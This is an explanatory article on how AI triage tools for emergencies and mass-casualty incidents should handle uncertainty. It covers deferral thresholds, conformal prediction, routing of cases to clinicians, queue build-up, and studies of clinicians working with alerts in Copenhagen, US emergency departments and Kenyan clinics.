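A probability near the threshold is a weak reason by itself to withhold a recommendation. For a patient exactly on the threshold, treating her as urgent and letting her wait have the same expected harm. Passing her to a clinician helps only if the clinician can learn something new. Pressing on her abdomen might add a lot, whereas rereading the same pulse and blood pressure would add little. Until someone has time to examine her, the software should show her estimated risk so that staff can compare her with the others waiting.

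Being confident about a triage category does not give a system the authority to assign it. If a hospital allows only a senior surgeon to put a casualty in the expectant category, software should not do so, even if it is 99% sure. The casualty keeps her current priority until the surgeon decides.

### Asking for one more fact

When a system only withholds its recommendation, staff can't tell whether it needs more information, such as a blood pressure reading, or whether a doctor must see the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) treats these as separate responses. It tested three language models on 50 synthetic patients, revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence on each, which made 200 test states. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician, and they were not told how much evidence remained.

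At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. When all the evidence had been revealed, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B requested more evidence in half the cases. At a disaster scene, a request like Qwen's could send a medic after a measurement that she can't get. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the software to requests for what the team can supply.

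Asking also didn't reliably increase the number of correct diagnoses. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after receiving the item it had chosen, against 57.1% after a randomly chosen item, and Yang and Wu treat even that difference as inconclusive. The extra fact seems to have made the model more likely to answer, but not much more accurate. The patients were invented, so the percentages don't carry over to triage, but a developer who adds an "ask" button should test whether it makes answers more accurate or only more frequent.

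### Chow's rule and the price of a review

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea of withholding uncertain predictions to work by Chow in 1957. Chow's rule compares the risk of a wrong answer with the price of giving none. If every wrong answer costs 1 and withholding costs d, the system should withhold when

1 − p_max > d

where p_max is the probability of the most likely answer. At d = 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

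Triage needs separate costs for a missed emergency (C_FN) and a false alarm (C_FP). Let C_R be the cost of passing the case to a clinician, including her time, the delay and her own mistakes. If the patient's risk is p, withholding is the cheapest choice when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

Suppose a missed emergency carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and a clinician's review 0.5. To minimize the expected penalty, the system should withhold its recommendation when the risk of an emergency is between 5% and 50%. In the validation of the Army's bleeding app, levels II (6.6% bleeding) and III (41%) fall within this range, so 77% of all patients would go to a clinician. If the penalty for a review is 0.7 instead, the range narrows to between 7% and 30%. Level II then falls just below the range and level III above it, so no patients would go to a clinician.

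The jump is this abrupt because the app has only three levels, but it also shows how much depends on C_R, which nobody can measure precisely. C_R also rises with the queue, because when every clinician is busy, each review takes one of them away from another patient. A band that a hospital chose on a quiet day would send far too many people for review after an earthquake.

### Conformal prediction sets

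Conformal prediction lets a system answer with a list instead of withholding. The list contains every level that the system can't reasonably rule out, and a simple version works like this:

1. The developers take n past patients whose correct colour they know and whom they did not use to train the model.
2. They note the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct colour, and sort these from lowest to highest.
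3. They choose an acceptable error rate α. The cut-off is the probability at position α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every colour with a probability at or above the cut-off.

With nine past casualties and an error rate of 10%, the position is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the cut-off is the lowest probability in the list. Suppose that is 0.30, and a new casualty gets 0.50 for yellow, 0.35 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.03 for black. The system displays "yellow or red", whereas a system that showed only its top choice would display "yellow".

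This method comes with a guarantee that few others can offer. The list will contain the correct colour with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, as long as the new patient and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. (Papers on the method call this probability "coverage", which is a different thing from the share of cases a system answers.)

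The guarantee is an average over all patients. If one casualty in ten is red, a system could leave red off the list for every one of them and still be right 90% of the time. The average can also fall when the mix of patients changes. If the lists are right for 95% of non-critical patients and 60% of critical ones, the average is 90% when one patient in seven is critical. If a bombing raises the critical share to half, the average drops to about 78%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

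Developers can protect against a change in the mix of triage colours by calculating a separate cut-off for each colour, so that the guarantee holds within each one. That doesn't help if the red casualties differ from earlier ones, for example if they have blast injuries and the earlier ones had been in car crashes. Nobody can recalculate the cut-offs for the new injuries until they know the correct colour for enough patients, and by then the incident may be over.

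A list of possible outcomes can also include the true one but be too broad to help with a decision. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applied the method, with separate cut-offs, to recordings of electrical activity in the womb. The lists contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes. Similarly, a triage system that listed green, yellow, red and black for every patient would always include the correct category but would not help staff decide whom to treat first.

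### When uncertainty does not change the action

"Yellow or red" is a poor answer only if the two colours lead to different treatment. Canal and colleagues built a design method around this idea. Developers first find techniques that suit the task, which for an already trained model means those that adjust its output without retraining it. They then pick a form that the decision-maker can use, such as a percentage or a list, and look up how well the candidate techniques score on general measures such as calibration. Finally, they identify the adjustable settings and tune them to minimise the loss from the decisions that people make with the output.

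One of their examples is a disaster in which a drone photographs the scene, software classifies each person's injuries, and a human operator decides what to do. The costs are invented for illustration:

| True state | No action | Send medical staff | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Delayed | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Immediate | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Expectant | 50 | 10 | 20 |

If the software gives even odds that someone is "delayed" or "immediate", sending medical staff has an average penalty of 2.5, compared with 15 for evacuation and 75 for doing nothing, so the operator can act without knowing which category is correct. If the choice is between "healthy" and "immediate", sending staff still has the lowest average penalty whenever the chance that the person is healthy is between about 7% and 76%. Withholding the classification in these cases would delay an action that is already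 the best choice given the uncertainty.

Canal and colleagues would then adjust the confidence figure on the operator's screen to minimize the losses from her decisions. This requires a model of how operators respond to confidence figures, which they assume is available. The losses they assign also don't depend on how many staff are left. With two medics and forty people on the ground, sending a medic to check one person takes scarce help away from the others, and the operator has to choose between people about whom the software is equally unsure.

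### Sending the cases where a clinician helps most

A limit on reviews raises the question of which cases should get them. The obvious choice is those about which the software is least certain. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that this isn't the best rule. (By "triage" they mean dividing any kind of case between software and people.) They look for the division that minimises

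E[(1 − π(x)) × ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) × ℓ(h, y)], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ b

In this formula x is the information on a case, y the correct answer, m(x) the model's answer and h the human's. The function ℓ gives the cost of an error, and E means the average. The rule π(x) is 1 if a person gets the case and 0 if the model keeps it, and b is the largest share of cases that people can take. For a given model, the best rule is to send a case to a person when

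E[ℓ(m(x), y) − ℓ(h, y)] > t

so what counts is how much more the model's answer is expected to cost than the person's. The threshold t is zero if people have time for every case where they would do better, and rises when they don't.

Take five casualties and a clinician who can review two of them, which makes b 40%:

| Casualty | Expected cost, software | Expected cost, clinician | Gain from review |
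|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Both the software and the clinician do worst on A. If the clinician reviews A and B, the two cases where the software's expected loss is highest, the total falls from 6.9 to 5.2. If she reviews B and C instead, it falls to 4.4. This is slightly better than the 4.5 from having her decide all five cases, because she would do worse than the software on E.

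Nobody knows the size of these errors at the time of the decision, because they depend on the correct answer. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model on past cases to predict which new cases the rule would send to a person. This training requires records with the correct answer and a human decision for each case, and emergency medical teams with paper files have few of these. The experiments were on content moderation and scientific discovery, so the method still needs to be tested on patients.

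The limit b is also an average share, so the number of reviews in any given hour may exceed what the staff can handle. Qiang and colleagues' limit is even looser. During training, they penalise their model if its average confidence falls below a target. If the target is 0.7 and every case gets a confidence of exactly 0.7, the model avoids the penalty, but a threshold of 0.75 would then send every patient to a clinician.

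### Whether confidence gives warning

All these methods require a system's confidence to be lower when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested this with EHR2Dial-Triage, a set of 4,041 nurse–patient conversations that language models generated from real emergency department records. Eleven models each read the completed conversations and scored every ESI level. The researchers took the highest of the five scores as the model's confidence. They counted an error as severe if a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient whom the hospital had put at level 1 or 2.

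Most of the models that made enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers. A hospital that used one of these models and deferred only the low-confidence cases would pass many routine patients to clinicians and let some of the most dangerous mistakes through. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when they made severe errors, which is encouraging, but their confidence scores for severe errors and correct answers could still overlap widely. To judge whether low confidence reliably flags severe errors, a developer would need to know what share of them falls below a given cut-off, and how many correct answers fall below it too.

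MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, made no severe errors of this kind, but only because it never assigned anyone level 4 or 5. Overall under-triage ranged from 34% to 62% across the models, so errors of a single level were common. These may be even harder to detect from a model's confidence.

Disagreement between two models is another possible warning sign. Zhou and Li tested five pairs of model set-ups on 300 online health questions. If both models in a pair gave the same level, the system accepted it, and if they differed, the question went to a person. Between 32.0% and 42.7% of questions went to a person. How far the accepted answers could be trusted depended on the level:

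| Level that both models gave | Share correct, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 45–56% |

Low accuracy at the urgent level is less serious than it sounds because most of these mistakes were over-triage. Of the 66 questions that both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B rated urgent, the published scores imply that 17 were urgent, 41 were less urgent and eight were emergencies.

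Both models made the same mistake on eight of the 26 emergencies in the set, which would have gone through with advice to see a clinician in a day or two. By the same calculation, each of the other pairs would miss between seven and ten emergencies. Zhou and Li's combined scores assume that human reviewers are always right, so better reviewers could not have corrected these errors. Zhou and Li recommend that people review every urgent and emergency case even when the models agree, which would have caught the eight. These numbers should be treated with some caution because two researchers set the correct levels without a clinician's check.

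### Filling gaps in the DARPA Triage Challenge

Some systems give an estimate in cases where others would give none. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency, robots assess casualties from a distance. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from Team Chiron, which came fourth of 11 teams in the first physical round. Its robot carried cameras, a microphone, radar and lidar, and separate software modules looked for individual signs such as severe bleeding, wounds and closed eyes. Dust and obstructed views often prevented a module from producing a result.

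The team filled these gaps with a Bayesian network, a diagram of signs joined by arrows, in which each sign has a probability that depends on the signs pointing to it (its "parents"). The probability of any complete set of findings is the product of these:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The team had no suitable data for learning the probabilities, so it interviewed three emergency medicine experts and converted their verbal estimates into numbers. "Almost always" became 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate link became 0.4 to 0.6. For a casualty with a head wound, the network sets the chance of closed eyes at 0.7. When a module reports a sign, the network updates the probabilities of all the others, and it can infer a likely cause from an effect. If a module reports nothing, the network averages over the possible values of the missing sign.

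Different groups built the modules and supplied them as sealed units that gave a label without a confidence value, so the network had to treat every label as certain. For example, if the probability of severe bleeding is 90% with an amputated leg and 20% without, the network puts the risk at 90% whenever a camera module reports an amputation. If the calculation allowed for such reports being right only 70% of the time, the risk would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A mistake by one module can therefore make the network overconfident about several other signs.

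The team tested the robot on 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, with nine signs each, or 180 items:

| | Answers, modules alone | Answers, with network | Correct, modules alone | Correct, with network | Wrong, modules alone | Wrong, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 19 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Respiratory distress | 6 | 19 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Wounds (four body regions) | 28 | 76 | 11 | 45 | 17 | 31 |
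| Alertness (eyes, speech, movement) | 9 | 57 | 3 | 23 | 6 | 34 |
| All signs | 55 | 171 | 25 | 96 | 30 | 75 |

Coverage rose from 31% to 95% of items. Rusiecki and colleagues report that "overall triage accuracy" rose from 14% to 53%, but these figures are the share of 180 signs that were correct. The robot did not assign triage categories, so the test doesn't show how many casualties would have been given the right colour. The researchers also left out a third scenario because of a hardware failure.

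By filling gaps, the network added a net 71 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, raising the number of wrong answers from 30 to 75. This carried no penalty in the competition, where a wrong answer scored the same as a blank. At a real scene, filling gaps would be worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For severe bleeding, the network added six correct answers and one wrong one, so the limit would be six times. For alertness, it added 20 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, so leaving the gaps would have been better unless errors were fairly harmless. The numbers are small, and they don't separate false alarms from missed signs, a distinction that matters a great deal for bleeding.

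Whether the system should guess a sign or leave it blank depends partly on how soon a medic can reach the casualty. If a medic is already coming, a blank prompts her to check, while a false "no severe bleeding" may lead her to go to somebody else. If nobody can reach the casualty for half an hour, a guess that is usually right may be the only basis for deciding whom to reach first. In both cases, the display should distinguish signs that a sensor detected from those that the network inferred, so that the medic knows which ones to check.

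### How deferred cases pile up

When a system doesn't guess, somebody has to take the case. Suppose 120 casualties arrive each hour, the software defers 45% of them, and the clinicians can review 40 an hour. That makes 54 deferred cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 14. After three hours, 42 people are waiting, and a new case that joins the end of the line waits 42/40 of an hour, or about 63 minutes. In general, after t hours the wait is

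t × (arrivals × share deferred − reviews) / reviews

with arrivals and reviews counted per hour. A critical patient who spends an hour in this line has been under-triaged in effect, even if the software never gave her a wrong level.

The clinicians can keep up only if the software defers no more than a third of cases, and even then queues will form when many casualties arrive at once. Only one of the five model pairs that Zhou and Li tested stayed below that limit, deferring 32.0% of cases. That pair also missed the most emergencies, ten of the 26. This may be partly chance because there were so few emergencies, but models that agree more often will also tend to share more mistakes.

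A disaster can raise the share of cases a system defers as well as the number of arrivals. More casualties have missing readings and unfamiliar injuries, so a system that defers 20% of cases on an ordinary day may well defer 45% after an explosion. A hospital that measures this share only in routine use would not discover the increase until a disaster was under way. Lowering the confidence threshold as the queue grows would reduce deferrals, but the system would then issue recommendations for the cases it is least suited to handle.

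### What happens to the patient meanwhile

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) concludes from earlier studies in medicine and other fields that withholding a recommendation is valuable when there is a fallback that fits the workflow. A hospital with time to spare can turn to a specialist, a more powerful model or another test, but a disaster team has fewer options.

The simplest fallback is a paper protocol. START takes well under a minute, so one responder with a card could assign a colour to nearly all the 54 deferred cases each hour. The clinicians could then see red cases first. If a quarter of the deferred cases are red, that is 13 or 14 an hour, and none of them needs to wait long. The other cases would wait longer, because the total backlog stays the same. After three hours, a new yellow case would wait about 95 minutes instead of 63. The card also works without power and avoids the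 errors a trained model can make on unfamiliar injuries. But it has its own errors and relies on many of the same vital signs as the software, so it is a poor second opinion on a casualty whose readings are misleadingly normal.

Another option is to give every deferred case a high priority until someone has reviewed it. This protects the patient when places are free, but otherwise it moves people to the front of the queue only because the software lacked information about them. If 20% of the 54 cases deferred each hour are critical, about 43 people who could have waited join the urgent group. A team could reserve this option for cases where a danger sign is present or the missing reading could reveal one, and stop using it when few places are left.

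A timed re-check suits cases that are close to the threshold or likely to become clearer. *DoC* (2026) describes a diagnostic model that follows a clinician's conversation with a patient and repeatedly chooses whether to defer or commit to a prediction. A triage system could do the same as new readings arrive, keeping a provisional triage colour in the meantime. The re-check needs a fixed time, a person responsible for it, and a limit on how often the system may postpone. For example, after the second inconclusive check, the case should go to a clinician however long the queue is.

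The woman beside the derailed carriage would need more than one of these measures. Under the paper protocol alone, she could wait an hour and a half with her yellow tag. A provisional red tag would get her a place sooner, but her readings are normal, so the team has no reason to choose her over dozens of others. If someone returns to re-check her every ten minutes, she could move up once her readings start to change.

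## Do clinicians decide better with the system than without it?

A triage score helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. A clinician may ignore the score when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and reading it takes time she could spend examining patients. Testing the software alone can't show how often these problems occur.

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Following and overriding can each help or harm:

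| | The score is right | The score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows it | An alert sends a medic back to a bleeding man she had tagged yellow | A medic leaves the woman from the derailment at yellow because the app shows average risk |
| The clinician overrides it | A medic dismisses an alert about a bleeding man because the last five were false | A medic feels the woman's rigid abdomen and tags her red |

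Suppose a clinician working alone correctly sorts 80 of 100 casualties into urgent and non-urgent, and the software correctly sorts 90. They are both right about 75 people and both wrong about five. They disagree about the other 20, and the software is right about 15 of those. If the clinician always keeps her own answer, the pair gets 80 right, and if she always accepts the software's, it gets 90. If she chose correctly in every disagreement, the pair would get 95, and if she chose wrongly in every one, it would get 75. To do better than the software alone, she has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 20 disagreements.

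### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The most direct test of whether people act on a machine's alert took place at an emergency call centre in Copenhagen. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) used software that analysed calls as they happened and updated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability crossed a threshold, a random process determined whether the dispatcher saw a warning. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the warning, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

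Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the warning appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the system suppressed it, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.15). They were about as fast in both groups, recognising an arrest on average 20 seconds after the warning appeared and 22 seconds after a suppressed warning would have appeared. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests while the warning was on the screen.

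Across all the calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for the dispatchers, but it also raised many false alarms. Of the 2,581 calls that the trial assigned to show a warning, 2,122 (82%) did not involve a confirmed arrest. The researchers estimated that obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but also triggered full cardiac arrest responses to 1,519 other calls, or about 28 for each extra arrest. So many false warnings gave dispatchers some reason to trust their own judgment instead. The software couldn't help them tell true warnings from false ones because, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, it didn't explain its predictions. The trial did not record why dispatchers ignored warnings, so alert fatigue is only a plausible inference.

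The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without warnings already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse with warnings to 7 points better. The main analysis also left out calls in which the software was wrong, so it can't show whether false warnings led dispatchers to send unneeded ambulances.

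These were routine calls in a well-equipped city, mostly about one patient at a time. Copenhagen could have handled the extra responses, which would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, but it might not have had the vehicles after an earthquake. Cardiac arrest would also be the wrong condition to target in a mass-casualty incident, because responders usually treat someone in cardiac arrest as dead or expectant. The finding that applies to disasters is that a prominent warning from an accurate system can leave decisions almost unchanged.

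### AI-supported triage in emergency departments

Nurses' decisions changed in three emergency departments of one US health system that introduced an AI triage tool between May 2021 and April 2023. The clinical results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) followed with an economic analysis. The tool uses vital signs, the main complaint and medical history to predict critical illness, emergency surgery and admission. It converts these predictions into a suggested acuity level from 1 to 5 and briefly explains it. The nurse can choose a different level.

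The analysis compared the 180 days before the tool arrived at each site with the 180 days after. The first row of this table follows from the published counts for the other levels:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

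Many more patients were assigned to the low-urgency levels, where staff can often treat them in a fast-track area without a bed. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, after adjusting for other changes. The study had no comparison group over the same months, so this estimate depends heavily on the adjustment, especially since the study covered the pandemic and its aftermath. Some of the researchers also work for Danaher, which sells diagnostic products.

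The shift between levels helps patients only if those whom nurses moved to a less urgent level could safely wait, and length of stay and revenue don't measure that. A disaster team would also care most about the most urgent end of the scale, where the number of patients hardly changed even though total visits rose by 9%. A field hospital may also have no fast-track area.

A two-month study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared a model's predictions of hospital admission with those of more than 500 nurses over nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. This gives some reason to doubt that human judgement will correct the software's errors, but admission is a poor measure of urgency. A patient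 with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted, but can wait while staff treat someone who is bleeding. The study also can't show what nurses would do after seeing the model's prediction, because the researchers combined the predictions statistically.

*Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* covers a situation much closer to a disaster. It describes software that recommends what to do with people who may have breathed an irritant gas. The software's recommendation matched nurses' choice of action for 241 of 286 patients (84.3%). That level of agreement is weak evidence of whether the software would improve decisions. To judge that, somebody would have to establish whether the nurse or the software was right in each of the 45 disagreements.

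### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open. A red pop-up warns of a possible danger. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can ignore the advice.

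Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a clinical officer named Njeri, who credits the tool with prompting her to find an infant's heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day. This is the most useful of the four outcomes, a correct prompt followed by someone who would otherwise have made a mistake. By then, Penda had already taken part in two large comparisons of clinicians with and without the tool:

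| | 2025 study | 2026 trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | Nearly 40,000 | About 9,300 analysed |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, and a comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |
| Clinicians' work, with AI against without | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan |
| Patients, with AI against without | 3.8% against 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% against 2.0% with treatment failure within 14 days |

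Neither difference in the last row was statistically significant.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first comparison. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They judged written records, so fuller notes may account for some of the apparent improvement in care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

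The most useful finding for other hybrid systems is that clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved after Penda began coaching them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, for whom the software generated warnings but didn't show them (35–40% of visits in both groups). Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians each week and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which chance could explain, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda had also sped up the software, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

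The later trial had no added incentives. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a nearly identical tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 24 patients in the comparison group and 329 in the AI group. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit or none.

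An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232, the panel must also have objected to many responses that followed part of it. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't record, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified.

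Penda's clinics have few senior doctors on hand, as a disaster team might, but the two have little else in common. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, the software needed typed notes and a connection to a remote model, and about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure whether or not their clinician had the tool. The patients were also not competing for scarce resources such as operating tables.

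### When a pair does better than either member

A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), helps explain these mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as they do in triage. The combination did considerably better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text.

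The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. In the example with 100 casualties, the clinician was right in only a quarter of the disagreements, so she had a poor basis for choosing which of the software's answers to reject.

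Doing better than both the person and the software alone is a demanding standard. In the same review, combinations usually did better than people alone, which may matter more to a team that would never let software triage unsupervised. The experiments covered many kinds of task, most of them unlike emergency work, so the average can't predict what a medic will do. It does suggest giving medics the cases where they have information the software lacks, such as a rigid abdomen.

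### How clinicians read silence and uncertainty

An AI system that defers a case to a person can still influence that person's decision. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), using wildlife photographs that a system had deferred. They varied whether participants knew that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People did best when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. Seeing a prediction that the system had rated as unreliable apparently led to worse decisions than seeing none.

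Clinicians responded less well to a deferral notice in the 259-participant experiment mentioned earlier, from *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025). They diagnosed hospital patients and chose treatments. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw incorrect predictions, and 64% when the software withheld those predictions and told them so. Withholding therefore restored most of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI, missing 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments.

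These results are consistent with clinicians taking "no prediction" as a mild sign that nothing was wrong, although the accuracy figures don't measure how they interpreted it. In triage, the same tendency would lead clinicians to under-triage patients when the system withholds a recommendation. Giving the reason for withholding it, such as a missing blood pressure reading, might prevent this, but neither experiment tested that.

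The absence of a warning is even harder to interpret when a system produces output only if it detects danger. In Copenhagen, the software was down for a quarter of all calls, and dispatchers couldn't tell whether it was running unless a warning appeared. If cardiac arrests were as common in those calls as in the rest, about 375 got no warning because the software was down, more than twice the roughly 167 that it missed while running. A dispatcher who was reassured by the absence of a warning would often have been relying on software that was down.

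An early version of Penda's system showed nothing when the software found no problems, and clinicians held up their work in case a warning was still on its way. Korom and colleagues added a green tick to show that the check was complete. But physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green result for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those that ended with a green result for treatment. For the choice of tests, error rates were about the same whether the final colour was green, yellow or red. A triage screen with a similar tick would need wording such as "check complete, no danger sign found", and staff would need to know how often that message is wrong.

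Another option is to state the system's uncertainty and give people more time when that uncertainty is high. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on this approach. Participants who had ten seconds disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Together with explanations, this made the joint decisions more accurate.

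Zhu and colleagues found language models that were at least as confident in their severe triage errors as in their correct answers. With these models, the same rule would lead a medic to review the most dangerous mistakes too quickly.

### Anchoring, fatigue and loss of skill

Rastogi and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Their experiments did not involve triage, but the times are realistic for it. A START assessment can take well under a minute, and spending 15 more seconds on each of forty casualties would add ten minutes.

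*Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a plan to measure anchoring in clinicians who decide which hospital patient to see first. Each of 32 clinicians ranks ten patients without help, then ranks ten others with a score displayed. Half see a simple index of abnormal blood tests, and half see the output of a model whose reasoning they can't inspect. If the scores anchor clinicians, the second rankings should match the scores more closely than the first rankings do. The researchers finished collecting data in January 2026 and expected to publish results in mid-2026.

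Even a clear result will need careful interpretation, because every clinician does the unaided task first, so practice or tiredness could affect the second set of rankings. The planned group comparison can reliably detect only a shift of about two places or more in the ranking, which the researchers call rather large. A clinician who moves closer to the software's ranking isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the software may be right. The study uses the clinicians' own consensus as its standard, so it can measure the software's influence better than any harm it causes.

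Researchers have less direct evidence on fatigue. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* describes nurses who have three to five minutes to triage each patient and become less efficient as they tire, but this is background to an interview study, and the researchers didn't measure it. Penda's developers saw alert fatigue while testing the software, when acknowledging one red warning could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. They fixed that fault and relaxed the requirement for a detailed medical history. Researchers in neither the Copenhagen nor the Penda study measured whether clinicians followed bad advice more often at the end of a long shift. That seems likely, since checking advice takes effort, but a tired clinician could also stop reading the alerts.

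Reading the AI's output appears to have added little time to consultations in Kenya. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI, although the full distribution suggested slightly longer consultations with it. Even a small delay would affect a triage nurse more, because she sees far more people in an hour.

Clinicians may also lose skill as they get used to the software, which matters because a disaster may cut it off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their centres adopted an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may account for some of the fall, and spotting growths on a video is quite unlike triage.

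Penda's data suggest the opposite. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first AI check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up, since missing vital signs triggered one. Turning the tool off for a few weeks and rating the same clinicians' work would separate these explanations. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode skills, but their trial was not designed to measure this.

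### Whether a required human decision protects patients

Apart from any legal requirement, there are sound medical reasons for a clinician to make the final triage decision. A clinician can notice that a sensor has fallen off or that the patient has stopped talking. A software fault can repeat the same error for every patient, while several clinicians are less likely to all make the same mistake. Many people would also want a decision to leave somebody untreated to be made by a person who can explain it to the family.

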